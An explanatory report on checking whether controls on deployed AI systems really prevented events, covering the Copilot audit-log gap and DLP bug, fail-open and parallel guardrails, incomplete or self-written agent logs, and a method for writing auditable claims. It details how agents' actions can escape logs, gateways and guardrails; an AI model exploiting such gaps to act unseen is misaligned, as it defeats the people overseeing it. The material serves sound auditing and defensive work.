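# Verifying that a control actually prevented something in deployed AI systems

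## What has to be shown when a control is said to have prevented something

Companies that run AI systems use controls, which are mechanisms meant to stop certain inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a filter may refuse some requests to a chatbot, and a permission check may keep an AI agent from emailing files outside the company. When a company says that a forbidden event didn't happen, it usually cites a log as evidence, pointing either to an entry marked "blocked" or to the lack of any entry. Verifying that the control prevented the event mostly means finding out whether the log would have looked the same if the control had failed.

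In August 2025, a case came to light in which somebody could read a file without the log showing it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can find and summarise files that its user has permission to open. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record in Copilot's audit log lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed for an answer, and the list has a field for accesses that a policy blocked. A security team would therefore use this log both to look for a leak and to prove that a block had worked.

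On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot had returned a file's contents without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he was trying to produce log entries to test a feature his company was building, and the entries were unreliable. He then found that a user could also cause the gap deliberately, for any file. The log still had an audit event for the conversation, but the event lacked the file's name (Office 365 IT Pros, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025), so an auditor who only counted events would have missed the problem.

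*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action "covered" if the log has an entry for it, and "recoverable" if the entry holds enough fields to reconstruct what happened. Its example of an action that is covered but not recoverable is a database call logged without the query or the data that came back. The Copilot conversations were covered, but the file access inside them was not recoverable.

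Microsoft repaired the flaw and did not plan to tell its customers. On 2 August it told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after the fix. He asked for a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities), and Microsoft answered that it assigns those only when customers have to act. But in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the Microsoft Security Response Center had promised CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers had anything to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical".

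Korman concedes that this fits the policy, but the policy seems a poor match for a broken log. Although customers had nothing to install, they had reason to reconsider every conclusion they had drawn from the log before the fix. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quotes in the same post, also call for disclosure when outside parties need to make a risk assessment. The affected period may be long. According to *AI assistant*, a report from the German technology news site heise, Michael Bargury had shown the logging problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year earlier.

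The number of incorrect logs is unknown. Because he found the gap by accident, Korman thinks most customers' logs were wrong, and Microsoft gave him no reason to think otherwise. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros ran a test and found the files listed correctly, which is good evidence that logging worked in that case but doesn't show whether the old records were accurate. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes another Microsoft logging gap, from 2025, that partly came back after it was fixed.

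### The parts of the system

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email. What it can do is produce a tool call, a request for some other piece of software to send one. The software that passes the request along is the harness, which Anthropic defines as the system that lets a model act as an agent: it processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Model and harness together make up an agent. A guardrail is a control that screens what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or the tool calls it proposes. For an agent that handles email, the whole chain looks like this:

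user's request → input guardrail → model → proposed tool call → permission check → email tool → mail server

The harness moves things from each station to the next and usually writes the log. The guardrail and the permission check sit at enforcement points, where a control can stop what passes through. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. The two can be different programs on different machines, and a "deny" from the decision point has no effect until the enforcement point acts on it.

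Controls also break. A fail-open control lets the request through when it cannot complete its check, and a fail-closed control refuses it. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the manual for a gateway that sits between applications and models, describes both settings. If a streamed answer held for inspection outgrows the buffer (262,144 bytes by default), the fail-closed setting blocks it and the fail-open setting releases text that has not been fully checked. Logs can also fail open. If the log's storage goes down and the agent carries on working, the log will show no incidents during the outage, even if some occurred.

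In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. This is awkward because the software that would have carried out a forbidden tool call is also the only source for the claim that it did not.

Operators often answer such doubts by pointing to cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and NIST's *Hash function* entry requires that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, as NIST's *Hash chain* entry describes it, each new block of data includes the fingerprint of the block before. If someone edits entry 50 later, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 51. A forger who controls the whole log can recompute everything from entry 50 onwards, so somebody else should hold a copy of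 a recent fingerprint. A digital signature, computed with the signer's secret key, lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. NIST's *digital signature* entry calls these origin authentication and data integrity. These methods protect the entries that exist, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a signed and chained log can omit events and still pass every check. The Copilot log could have had a flawless hash chain even though its entries were incomplete.

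### Four claims inside "it was blocked"

Suppose an agent at some firm tries to email a customer list to an outside address, and the operator reports that the attempt was blocked. The operator might mean any of these:

1. The control returned a deny decision.
2. The email went no further.
3. No customer list got out by another route.
4. Without the control, harm would have followed.

Each can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own evidence.

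The deny decision is the easiest to document. A record from the component that made the decision is enough if it identifies the exact tool call, the rule and its version, the time and the verdict. But this record shows only the verdict, not whether the action was stopped. API7's gateway, for example, has a monitor mode that operators use to test new rules on live traffic. When a rule matches, the gateway logs that it "would block" the content and then lets it through, so anyone who counts those entries as blocks is counting content that the gateway allowed. A less obvious version of this problem can occur in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, where a developer can save time by running an input guardrail in parallel with the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises against this when starting the agent is costly or risky, because the agent may already be working when the guardrail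 rejects the input.

To show that the email went no further, somebody has to check downstream of the enforcement point. The obvious place is the mail server's delivery log, if it covers the right minutes and the agent cannot write to it. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic explains that an agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, when a transcript contains "Email blocked", the outcome is the state of the outbox. In its guidance for security work, OpenAI tells developers to record both decisions and execution outcomes, and to fail closed if a review times out.

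The claim about other routes is much larger, and operators tend to make it without noticing. It covers every way a customer list could leave the firm, not just one email. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can reach their effects, and a control can check only the paths that cross the point where it sits. An agent whose tool calls all pass through a gateway may still start a program that opens a network connection directly, and the gateway will hold no decision about that connection. Guardrails inside the harness can miss things too. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, so it does not check text that a later agent picks up. The evidence for this claim therefore starts with an inventory of routes. For each route, the operator needs proof that it crosses an enforcement point, proof that something else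 closes it, or a record at the far end that would show the list leaving.

People outside the firm usually care most about whether the control averted harm, and no log can settle that alone, because it can't record what would have happened without the control. The address may have been a dead mailbox, or the "customer list" may have been test data and the block a false alarm that wasted an employee's afternoon. A later control might have caught the email anyway, or the agent, once refused, might have sent the same list out through a web form. Counts of blocks are especially weak evidence. For example, API7's gateway labels some responses "guardrail-blocked" because it found nothing in them that it could scan, even though no rule matched. Showing that a control averted harm requires a comparison, such as between similar traffic with the control on and with it off. The result is an estimate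 with a margin of error, usually for a whole class of attempts and seldom for one email.

An operator can often prove the deny decision and the stopped email but has only partial evidence for the rest. That is acceptable, but it is misleading for a sales document to present a dashboard's count of decisions as the number of attacks prevented.

### When a silent log is evidence

Evidence about other routes consists mostly of silence: no log, anywhere, shows the customer list leaving. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on how likely the logs were to show it if it had left. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write *p* for the chance of a breach before anyone looks at the log, and *d* for the chance that the log would show a breach if there had been one. Assume for simplicity that the log never reports a breach that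 did not occur. Then

chance of a breach, given a silent log = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 10%, then out of a thousand firms, 100 have had a breach and 900 have not. If their logs would show a breach 90% of the time, 90 of the breached firms find out and 10 see nothing. That leaves 910 firms with silent logs, and 10 of them, about 1.1%, have had a breach, which is roughly a ninth of the original risk. If the logs would show a breach only 30% of the time, 70 breached firms see nothing, and 70 out of 970 is about 7.2%, so an auditor who began at 10% has learned very little. At *d* = 0 the figure stays at 10%. It falls below 1% only if the logs would show more than about 91% of breaches.

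In real logs, *d* varies with the route and the person. API7 warns that its gateway runs no guardrail on file uploads and downloads, and that the guardrail fields in those records stay empty. An empty field there looks like a clean result, but *d* is zero for those routes as far as the guardrail's records go. With the Copilot gap, *d* varied by person, because the log would presumably have recorded many ordinary users but none who knew the trick. Suppose half of all possible breaches are accidents that a log would show 90% of the time, and half are deliberate uses of such a gap, which it would never show. The average *d* is then 45%, and a silent log lowers the probability of a breach from 10% to about 5.8%. About 91% of that remaining probability comes from deliberate breaches. The silent log has mostly ruled out accidents, which were probably not the security team's main concern.

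A longer period without logged breaches is better evidence that none occurred only if the log could have detected them. If a log detected each breach independently, with a *d* of 30%, it would miss ten out of ten only about 3% of the time, so a long period without any would be strong evidence. But a log with a blind spot misses every breach that falls within it, however many there are. A year of clean Copilot logs was therefore no better than a week of them as evidence that nobody had used the gap.

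So the number that matters is *d*, which nobody can determine from the silent log itself. For each route that matters, someone has to send through an event that the log should catch and check whether it appears, as Korman did by accident.

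## Writing the claim so that records can settle it

Before anyone can measure how often a log would reveal a breach, someone has to decide what counts as a breach and which log should show it. Operators rarely write claims that specify both. For example, "A person approves every external email" leaves open what counts as approval, which months the claim covers and which record an auditor should check. Zhao describes a method for writing claims about agents that answers these questions before anyone looks at a log.

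On this definition, a claim is auditable when its author has fixed four things in advance:

1. the policy, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule that turns those records into a verdict

An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" because it names no policy. The claim should also say who writes the records, because a record's value depends on who produced it and who could have changed it. The operator should set the rule for judging the logs before reading them, because an operator who chooses it afterward can usually find one that the logs satisfy. Zhao adapts this scheme from ISAE 3000 and ISA 315, two standards for professional auditors.

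### Three verdicts

A claim that every action in scope met a policy is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one of those actions broke it. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Some violations consist of something missing, such as an email sent without approval. To establish that violation, the auditor needs approval records that are complete for the period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its record lost.

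Logging more events does not necessarily make a claim decidable. *Auditable Agents*, which applies the same idea to single actions, proves that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can decide the policy from the log, however many events it holds. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of a bank where one agent is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows a read and then a message, both permitted. Whether the barrier between the two sides held depends on whether the message drew on the documents, and a log that doesn't trace where content came from looks the same either way.

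### The March emails

Zhao works through one claim in detail, using records constructed for teaching. Nobody ran an agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence about real firms' logs.

A firm's agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm says a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim is that, from 1 to 31 March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them together.

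The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it would not cover a customer list pasted into the body of one. Anyone who receives a claim in this form should compare it with the original statement to see what was left out.

Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Zhao then varies the evidence available to the auditor across five states, labelled A to E.

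In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows that the agent may email any domain and that somebody set up an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but not whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration doesn't record emails.

In state B, all three logs match for one email. The agent's entry names a grant, and the server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email therefore met P-7, but the claim holds only if the logs match in the same way for every other delivery in March.

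State C decides the case. The agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a user had apparently clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The gateway shows the delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it, so the March claim is contradicted. The click doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface recorded it and P-7 requires a grant. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the server. The verdict doesn't establish whether the user meant to send the email, though they may well have.

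In state D, the agent's entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. No surviving record shows a grant, but the lost log may have contained one, so the verdict on this email is undecidable rather than a violation. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate finding.

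State E's evidence looks the strongest because the agent's log has signatures and a hash chain, and both verify. But the log lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so the verdict is again undecidable until some record shows who sent it. The claim would have been decidable if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

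The case also shows how a firm could follow a logging standard and still lack the records to settle the claim. The minimum fields for an audit record in the IETF draft include the agent, the tool, the action requested and the time, but not the recipient or the attachment. If the grant log held only the minimum, no auditor could tell which emails a grant covered.

### Why the operator's own log cannot support the claim

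Zhao proves that some evidence, however clean it looks, can never support a claim of this kind. The proofs are short but depend on a model of who can do what.

The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot control this writer or alter its records. A *world* is one full history of the period, including the records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

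The central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the auditor reads exactly the same records in two worlds, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds, and either of the other verdicts, "supported" or "contradicted", would be wrong in one of them.

Each corollary follows from constructing the second world. For coverage, suppose the auditor reads only the operator's log and finds nothing wrong. If the claim is true, the second world is the same except that the agent also sends one email without a grant and doesn't log it. The claim is false in that world but the log is unchanged, so by the lemma the verdict is "undecidable". This works for any clean log, so no sound rule returns "supported" from the operator's log alone. The same applies to an independent log if the agent can bypass it,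 because the extra email would leave that log unchanged too.

If only the agent's interface recorded an approval, the record can't show that a person authorized the action, because the interface could have written the same confirmation when no one approved anything. An independent record has the same weakness if it omits an important value. For example, a grant that reads only "may send email" would look the same if the person had approved a different recipient.

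The third corollary is that integrity and completeness are separate properties, though operators often conflate them in phrases like "complete, tamper-proof logs". In the second world of the coverage argument, the missing email never had an entry, so the hash chain and the signature still verify. A fingerprint of the log held by an outside party also matches, because nobody edited the log afterwards. In *Hearsay*, a harness made to write false records passed its own hash-chain check every time. Numbering events can help if someone other than the audited party does it. In the *HANSARD* (2026) design, separate witness components number each event on a channel, so an omission leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that pass a witness. A harness that numbers its own entries can omit an event and give the next number to the next event it records, which leaves no gap.

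Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it, because one authenticated exception is enough to refute it, while support requires records that would have shown any exception. If the records show an action in scope and a complete grant log holds no grant for it, "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records. The action must have taken place, because neither side invents actions, and a complete log would have held any grant for it.

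This asymmetry gives operators a reason not to keep independent records, because claims are harder to contradict without such records and the worst verdict an operator usually faces is "undecidable". Buyers should treat that verdict as the operator's failure to support its claim, at least when the operator could have kept the record.

The proofs also require that a sound rule never be wrong, so they treat a log that would reveal 99% of violations the same as no log at all. By the formula in the previous section, finding no violation in such a log would cut a 10% chance of a breach to about 0.1%, which most people would consider good evidence. "Undecidable" here means only that the records do not rule out a violation, whether one is likely or not. An auditor who reports it should also estimate how much the log would have caught.

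### Two prevention claims, rewritten

Prevention claims are harder to check because they are about things that didn't happen. To check that "no prompt flagged by filter F reached model M in March", it is safer to start with everything the model received and require a "pass" verdict for each input than to start with the list of flagged prompts and look for each one among the inputs. That list comes from the filter's log, and if the operator writes the log, they can leave out a flagged prompt that got through. Similarly, "no denied refund was paid" can be checked by requiring an approval for every refund paid.

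Suppose the operator rents model M from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs filter F in front of it, and pays refunds through the payment company Stripe. The two claims might then look like this, with version numbers and dates chosen for illustration:

| | Flagged prompts | Denied refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Filter F, version 2.3, in blocking mode, must pass the exact text before M receives it | Refund rules, version 5: the approval service must approve a refund before payment |
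| Actions and period | Every input that M received from the firm's AWS accounts, 1–31 March | Every customer refund that started in March from the firm's Stripe accounts, with its status on 30 April |
| Records and writers | Filter verdicts (a security team outside the audited party); model inputs (AWS) | Approvals and denials (the finance team's approval service); refunds and balance entries (Stripe) |
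| Contradicted if | M received an input for which a complete verdict log holds no pass | Stripe paid a refund for which a complete decision log holds no prior approval |
| Supported if | The AWS log covers every input, and each has a matching pass | Stripe's records cover every refund, and each one paid has a matching approval |
| Undecidable | In all other cases | In all other cases |

Both new claims are stricter than the originals. A prompt that skipped the filter now counts as a violation even though it was never flagged, and so does a refund that nobody reviewed, even though it was never denied. That seems right, since most people who hear "no flagged prompt got through" assume that the filter checked every prompt.

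The AWS record is better than an operator's own log in one respect. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, AWS itself fills in the request text, model, caller and every other field except some optional tags. But the logging is off by default and covers calls through only one of the service's endpoints (the addresses that programs call). A firm that also uses another endpoint must close it or narrow the claim. AWS also delivers the log only to storage in the customer's own account, so the operator might be able to delete entries. Zhao's model assumes the operator cannot do this. The auditor therefore needs evidence that logging stayed on all month and that nobody could remove entries afterwards.

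If F is AWS's own filter, its version is harder to pin down because, as *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains, AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically. An auditor in June may be unable to rerun the filter as it was in March, so the claim has to rest on verdicts recorded at the time. Whoever writes the claim must also decide whether "reached" means that the model processed the text or that its answer came back. When the filter blocks an input, AWS returns a preset message, "discards" the model's inference and doesn't charge for it. Neither that wording nor a bill with no model charge shows whether the model had started work on the prompt.

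"Paid" is just as ambiguous. The status field described in Stripe's *The Refund object* is a better test than the entry types in Stripe's *Balance transaction types*, which classify movements into and out of a merchant's balance. A refund marked "succeeded" counts as paid, one marked "failed" or "canceled" doesn't, and one still pending on 30 April is undecidable. Counting balance entries marked "refund" is less reliable because Stripe creates that entry when a card refund starts, and the money can come back if the customer's bank cannot process it. Stripe also uses that label when a merchant collects less than the amount it first reserved on a card, although nobody asked for a refund. Another type, "payment_refund", covers both money going out to a customer and money returning after a failed refund.

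A denied request usually has no Stripe refund number to match against Stripe's log. The approval service should therefore record the original charge, the amount and the time of each decision, so that an auditor can look for any refund against that charge. The rewritten claim covers only refunds through Stripe, but money can reach the customer in other ways. A customer who disputes the charge through their bank may get the money back without a refund, which Stripe records as an "adjustment". An employee could also send a bank transfer, which wouldn't appear in Stripe's records. To claim that the customer got no money, the operator also needs the dispute entries and the bank statements.

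### Where the method stops

Zhao's conditions are necessary to support the claim, but they aren't sufficient. Supporting it also requires, for example, a gateway that no action can bypass.

The assumption that independent writers are accurate is probably the weakest part of the model. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), the test system used ordinary logging software with default settings, and the experimenter repeatedly killed and restarted the log forwarders. The one that copied the access logs skipped any lines written while it was down. A record of the system's final state was missing 38% to 41% of the actions, because later actions can overwrite or undo earlier ones. These losses occurred without tampering, and losses like them can mislead an auditor in either direction. If the gateway loses the record of a delivery, the auditor may support a false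 claim, and if the authorization server loses the record of a grant, the auditor may accuse a firm that did nothing wrong.

A well-formed record can also be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) built automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record passes all of them, because its truth depends on something outside the record.

Logs also can't settle rules about meaning. For a rule such as "The email discloses no identifying information", somebody has to read the email and judge it. The prompt claim avoids this problem because it is about what F decided, not whether the prompt was dangerous. As a result, a dangerous prompt that F wrongly passed complies with the policy.

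Firms that use a language model for this work should check that it returns "undecidable" when the records can't settle the claim. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models whether something was absent, sometimes giving them incomplete evidence. When the evidence did not cover the question, the models gave a confirmed "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of cases. Stating the rule explicitly reduced this to 27%, 13% and 45%. Larger models may do better, but this error matters most here because it means treating a partial log as proof that nothing happened.

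Nobody has yet tested the method. Zhao describes a test in which testers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, re-sign a shortened log, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict and how often they wrongly report a violation. The proofs show which evidence cannot support a claim, but without such a test we don't know whether auditors who use the worksheet make fewer mistakes than auditors who don't.

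## Checking that a blocked input never reached the model

Under the rewritten prompt claim, any input that reached the model without first passing the filter is a violation. An operator can commit such violations with the filter switched on and working, because text enters a model by several routes and a verdict stops nothing unless the model waits for it. The check has five steps:

1. List every route by which text can enter the model's context, meaning everything the model processes to produce an answer.
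2. Find where the guardrail sits on each route, if there is one.
3. Establish whether the model call waits for the verdict.
4. Establish what happens to the input if the guardrail times out or breaks.
5. Compare the block records with the request log, token usage and bill on the model's side.

The log comparison comes last because a log can't reveal anything about a route that nobody connected to it.

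### Routes into the context

Text reaches the model through the user's prompt, files that the system retrieves, the results of tool calls, and the memory of earlier turns. The same text can arrive twice, because software may retry a failed call, send the text to a fallback model, or pass it to a sub-agent.

In early 2026, a Microsoft control failed for some mail folders. Microsoft's data loss prevention software lets customers keep labelled content away from Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a rule, which excludes any email, Office document or PDF labelled "Confidential". Customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected,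 so the rule could have protected an email in the recipient's inbox while Copilot summarised the sender's copy.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault, but that the fix had still not reached all customers on 19 February. Some customers may therefore have gone without the protection for about four weeks, or longer if 21 January was only the date of the first complaint and not of a faulty update. Microsoft had not confirmed how many customers the bug affected when Petri published *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

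Nobody appears to have found the fault by reading a log of blocked inputs. A writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, whose own organisation was affected, learned of it from a reader's comment. The harm was probably limited, since Microsoft says Copilot returned only emails that the user had written. Microsoft also says its "data protection policies remained intact", but this may mean only that the rule was still in the settings while Copilot ignored it.

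After the fix, the same author sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A model that had received the email along with an instruction to keep it secret could have given the same reply, so the test doesn't show that the content stayed out of the model's context, only that it stayed out of the answer. Microsoft says that blocked items can still appear in Copilot's citations, but that Copilot doesn't access their content. Checking that claim requires a record of what the model received.

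Even when the policy works, it doesn't cover calendar invites, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive, and DLP can't scan files that a user uploads with a prompt. Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, reports longer delays from tests that included a policy to stop Copilot from using external email. A claim that the control worked should therefore cover only the period starting with the first block someone observed, which may come days after an administrator saved the setting.

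Other products have similar gaps:

- **Retrieved files.** AWS lets developers apply a Bedrock guardrail to the user's input alone, leaving out search results, conversation history and system instructions. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the filter that looks for malicious instructions inside documents works only if the developer has marked where each document begins and ends, as Microsoft explains.
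- **Tool results.** Microsoft offers checks on tool calls and tool responses for agents only, and both are still in preview. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the toolkit for building agents discussed earlier, tool guardrails cover functions that the developer defines. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files.
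- **Memory.** OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a separate library called OpenAI Guardrails, warns developers not to add a message to the conversation history until it has passed. Otherwise the blocked message stays in the history, and the application sends it to the model on every later turn.
- **Retries and fallbacks.** The gateway company Portkey can respond to a failed output check by retrying or switching to a fallback, unless the answer is streamed. Either response would normally send the same input to a model again.
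- **Sub-agents.** As mentioned earlier, input guardrails in the Agents SDK skip every agent after the first.
- **Speech.** Microsoft doesn't apply its filter to audio models such as Whisper, so an application that transcribes speech has to check the resulting text before passing it on.

If a route on the list has no enforcement point, the operator has to close it or exclude it from the claim.

### Whether the model waits for the verdict

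A blocking guardrail finishes before the model starts, whereas a parallel one runs alongside it to save time. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a manual page for the Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

Suppose a guardrail needs 400 milliseconds to reach a verdict, and the agent calls its first tool after 250:

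| Time | Agent | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model starts processing the input | The check starts |
| 250 ms | A tool runs | The check is still running |
| 400 ms | The SDK raises an error and halts the run | The check returns a block |

The user can see "blocked", and the guardrail's log can hold a real block verdict, even though the model has already read the input and the agent has acted on it. This hardly matters if the agent only looked up the weather, but if it sent an email, halting the run 150 milliseconds later can't undo that.

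With `runInParallel: false`, the check would still end at 400 milliseconds, but the model would never start on the blocked input. Every legitimate request would take 400 milliseconds longer, which is presumably why many developers keep the default.

In parallel mode, the result can change from one request to the next. If the guardrail had answered in 200 milliseconds, it would have stopped the tool call, but the model would already have read the input. One test with a fast verdict is therefore weak evidence of what happens when heavy load slows the guardrail. For each blocked request, the auditor needs the times of the verdict, the first model call and the first tool call. Clocks on different machines can be out of sync, so a gap of a few milliseconds doesn't show which event came first.

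An auditor can also use allowed requests to check whether a guardrail runs before the model or in parallel with it. Every allowed request has both a pass verdict and a model call, so the auditor can compare their times, which isn't possible when a blocking guardrail stops an input and no model call is made. If model calls regularly begin before their pass verdicts, the guardrail runs in parallel, even if the configuration file sets it to run first.

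This test helps when the documentation is unclear. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, which documents another gateway, states in one place that input guardrails "always run before the request is sent to the model". Elsewhere it says that input validation, which can block a prompt but not change it, runs while the model request is already in flight, and that the gateway cancels the request if validation fails. The second account is more detailed, and it fits TrueFoundry's note that validation often overlaps with the model call in request traces. Customers can check their own traces to see which account is true of their traffic.

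A stage's name can also be misleading about when it runs. The OpenAI Guardrails library has a "preflight" stage that runs before the model call and an "input" stage that runs in parallel with it. OpenAI gives moderation as an example of a preflight check, but its sample configuration puts moderation in the input stage, so a developer who copies the sample gets a check that runs in parallel with the model call.

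LangWatch's *Guardrails* describes a gateway with a stricter design. Its "pre" checks run before the gateway contacts the model provider, and if one blocks a prompt, the gateway makes no call and incurs no cost. This is the kind of check to use if an operator wants to claim that the main model never received a blocked prompt.

### Which model is meant

Even a blocking guardrail may itself be a language model that reads the blocked input. In OpenAI's example, a second agent reads the user's message and decides whether it asks for help with maths homework. Neither agent in the sample code specifies a model, so both would presumably run on the same default one. In that case, "the input never reached the model" is false even though the guardrail worked. The claim should name the agent or call that the input did not reach, since a model's name may not distinguish the guardrail from the main agent.

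Whether it matters that a guardrail reads a blocked input depends on the policy. A guardrail without tools can read malicious instructions if the aim is to stop an agent with email access from following them. But if the policy is meant to keep personal data away from outside companies, the guardrail may itself disclose that data. TrueFoundry, for example, runs its built-in content moderation on an OpenAI service, and its detection of personal data and prompt injection on Microsoft services. When it blocks a prompt for containing a medical record number, the prompt has already gone to another company, and the operator should say so.

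A guardrail can also check every input and still block the wrong ones. The first example in OpenAI's SDK manual tests whether a message is about maths homework but triggers when it isn't. Anyone who copied it would block ordinary customers and let the homework through, while the log recorded many blocks. The version in OpenAI's other guide has the correct condition.

### When the check breaks or the answer streams

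Guardrails often run as separate services that sometimes time out or go down, and products differ in what they do with the request when that happens. They also differ in how they handle streaming, where the user receives the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Streaming matters even for a claim that an input was blocked, because if the check catches a bad request late, the user may already have received part of the answer.

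| Product | If the guardrail fails | If the answer streams |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | By default the request continues and the result reads "not triggered" | The user receives text while output checks run |
| Microsoft Azure | The request completes unfiltered, with an error marker in the response | The user receives each segment as it is completed, until the filter detects something |
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Not covered in AWS's general explanation | Not covered there either |
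| LangWatch | By default the gateway refuses the request | A check on each piece lets it through after 50 ms without an answer; a check on the whole answer can only flag it |
| TrueFoundry | Depends on the setting chosen | No output checks run |

OpenAI's default is the most troublesome for an auditor. The library calls it "fail-safe", but in this report's terms it is fail-open. If a developer misspells the name of the guardrail's model, the guardrail can't run, and each request continues with the same "not triggered" value that a clean input would get. The results could look clean for months even though no check had run. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` raises an error instead. If an operator has used the default, the auditor should look for evidence that the guardrail ran, such as the guardrail's model calls in the provider's log.

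Azure leaves better evidence of a filter failure. When the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the answer with an ordinary success code and a field that reads "The contents are not filtered". The status code alone doesn't show the failure, so the log has to include that field.

AWS's general explanation of Bedrock covers what happens when an evaluation succeeds or leads to an intervention, but not what happens when an evaluation never finishes. A customer would have to find that out from AWS's more specific documentation or by testing.

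TrueFoundry lets customers choose what happens when a guardrail has an error. "Enforce" blocks the request, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets it through, and "Audit" lets every request through and only logs violations. TrueFoundry recommends starting with Audit and moving to Enforce when a customer needs strict compliance. This is sensible for avoiding outages, but one month's records may then cover all three modes, so the auditor needs the date of each change.

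LangWatch's defaults are strict for checks on whole requests and responses, but a switch in its control panel, "Default-block on evaluator failure", has a misleading label. According to LangWatch, the gateway fails open when the switch is on and closed when it is off. An administrator who turned it on for extra safety would remove the protection. The switch doesn't affect checks on streamed pieces, which always fail open. LangWatch gives conflicting accounts of whether its counter of fail-open events includes those failures, so a zero may not mean that every piece was checked.

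A tester can check all these settings in a copy of the system by disconnecting the guardrail, sending a harmless request and looking for a model call. The test is worth repeating with a guardrail that answers very slowly, since a product may handle a timeout differently from a refused connection. Separate settings control what the system does when it can't write its log.

Streaming weakens output checks in almost every product here. OpenAI warns that forbidden content may briefly appear before a guardrail triggers. Portkey runs its output checks after the stream finishes and sends the results as an extra piece at the end, leaving the customer's application to act on them. By then the user may have read the whole answer. A log entry for a failed check on a streamed answer is therefore evidence of detection, but to claim prevention an operator also has to show when the text stopped.

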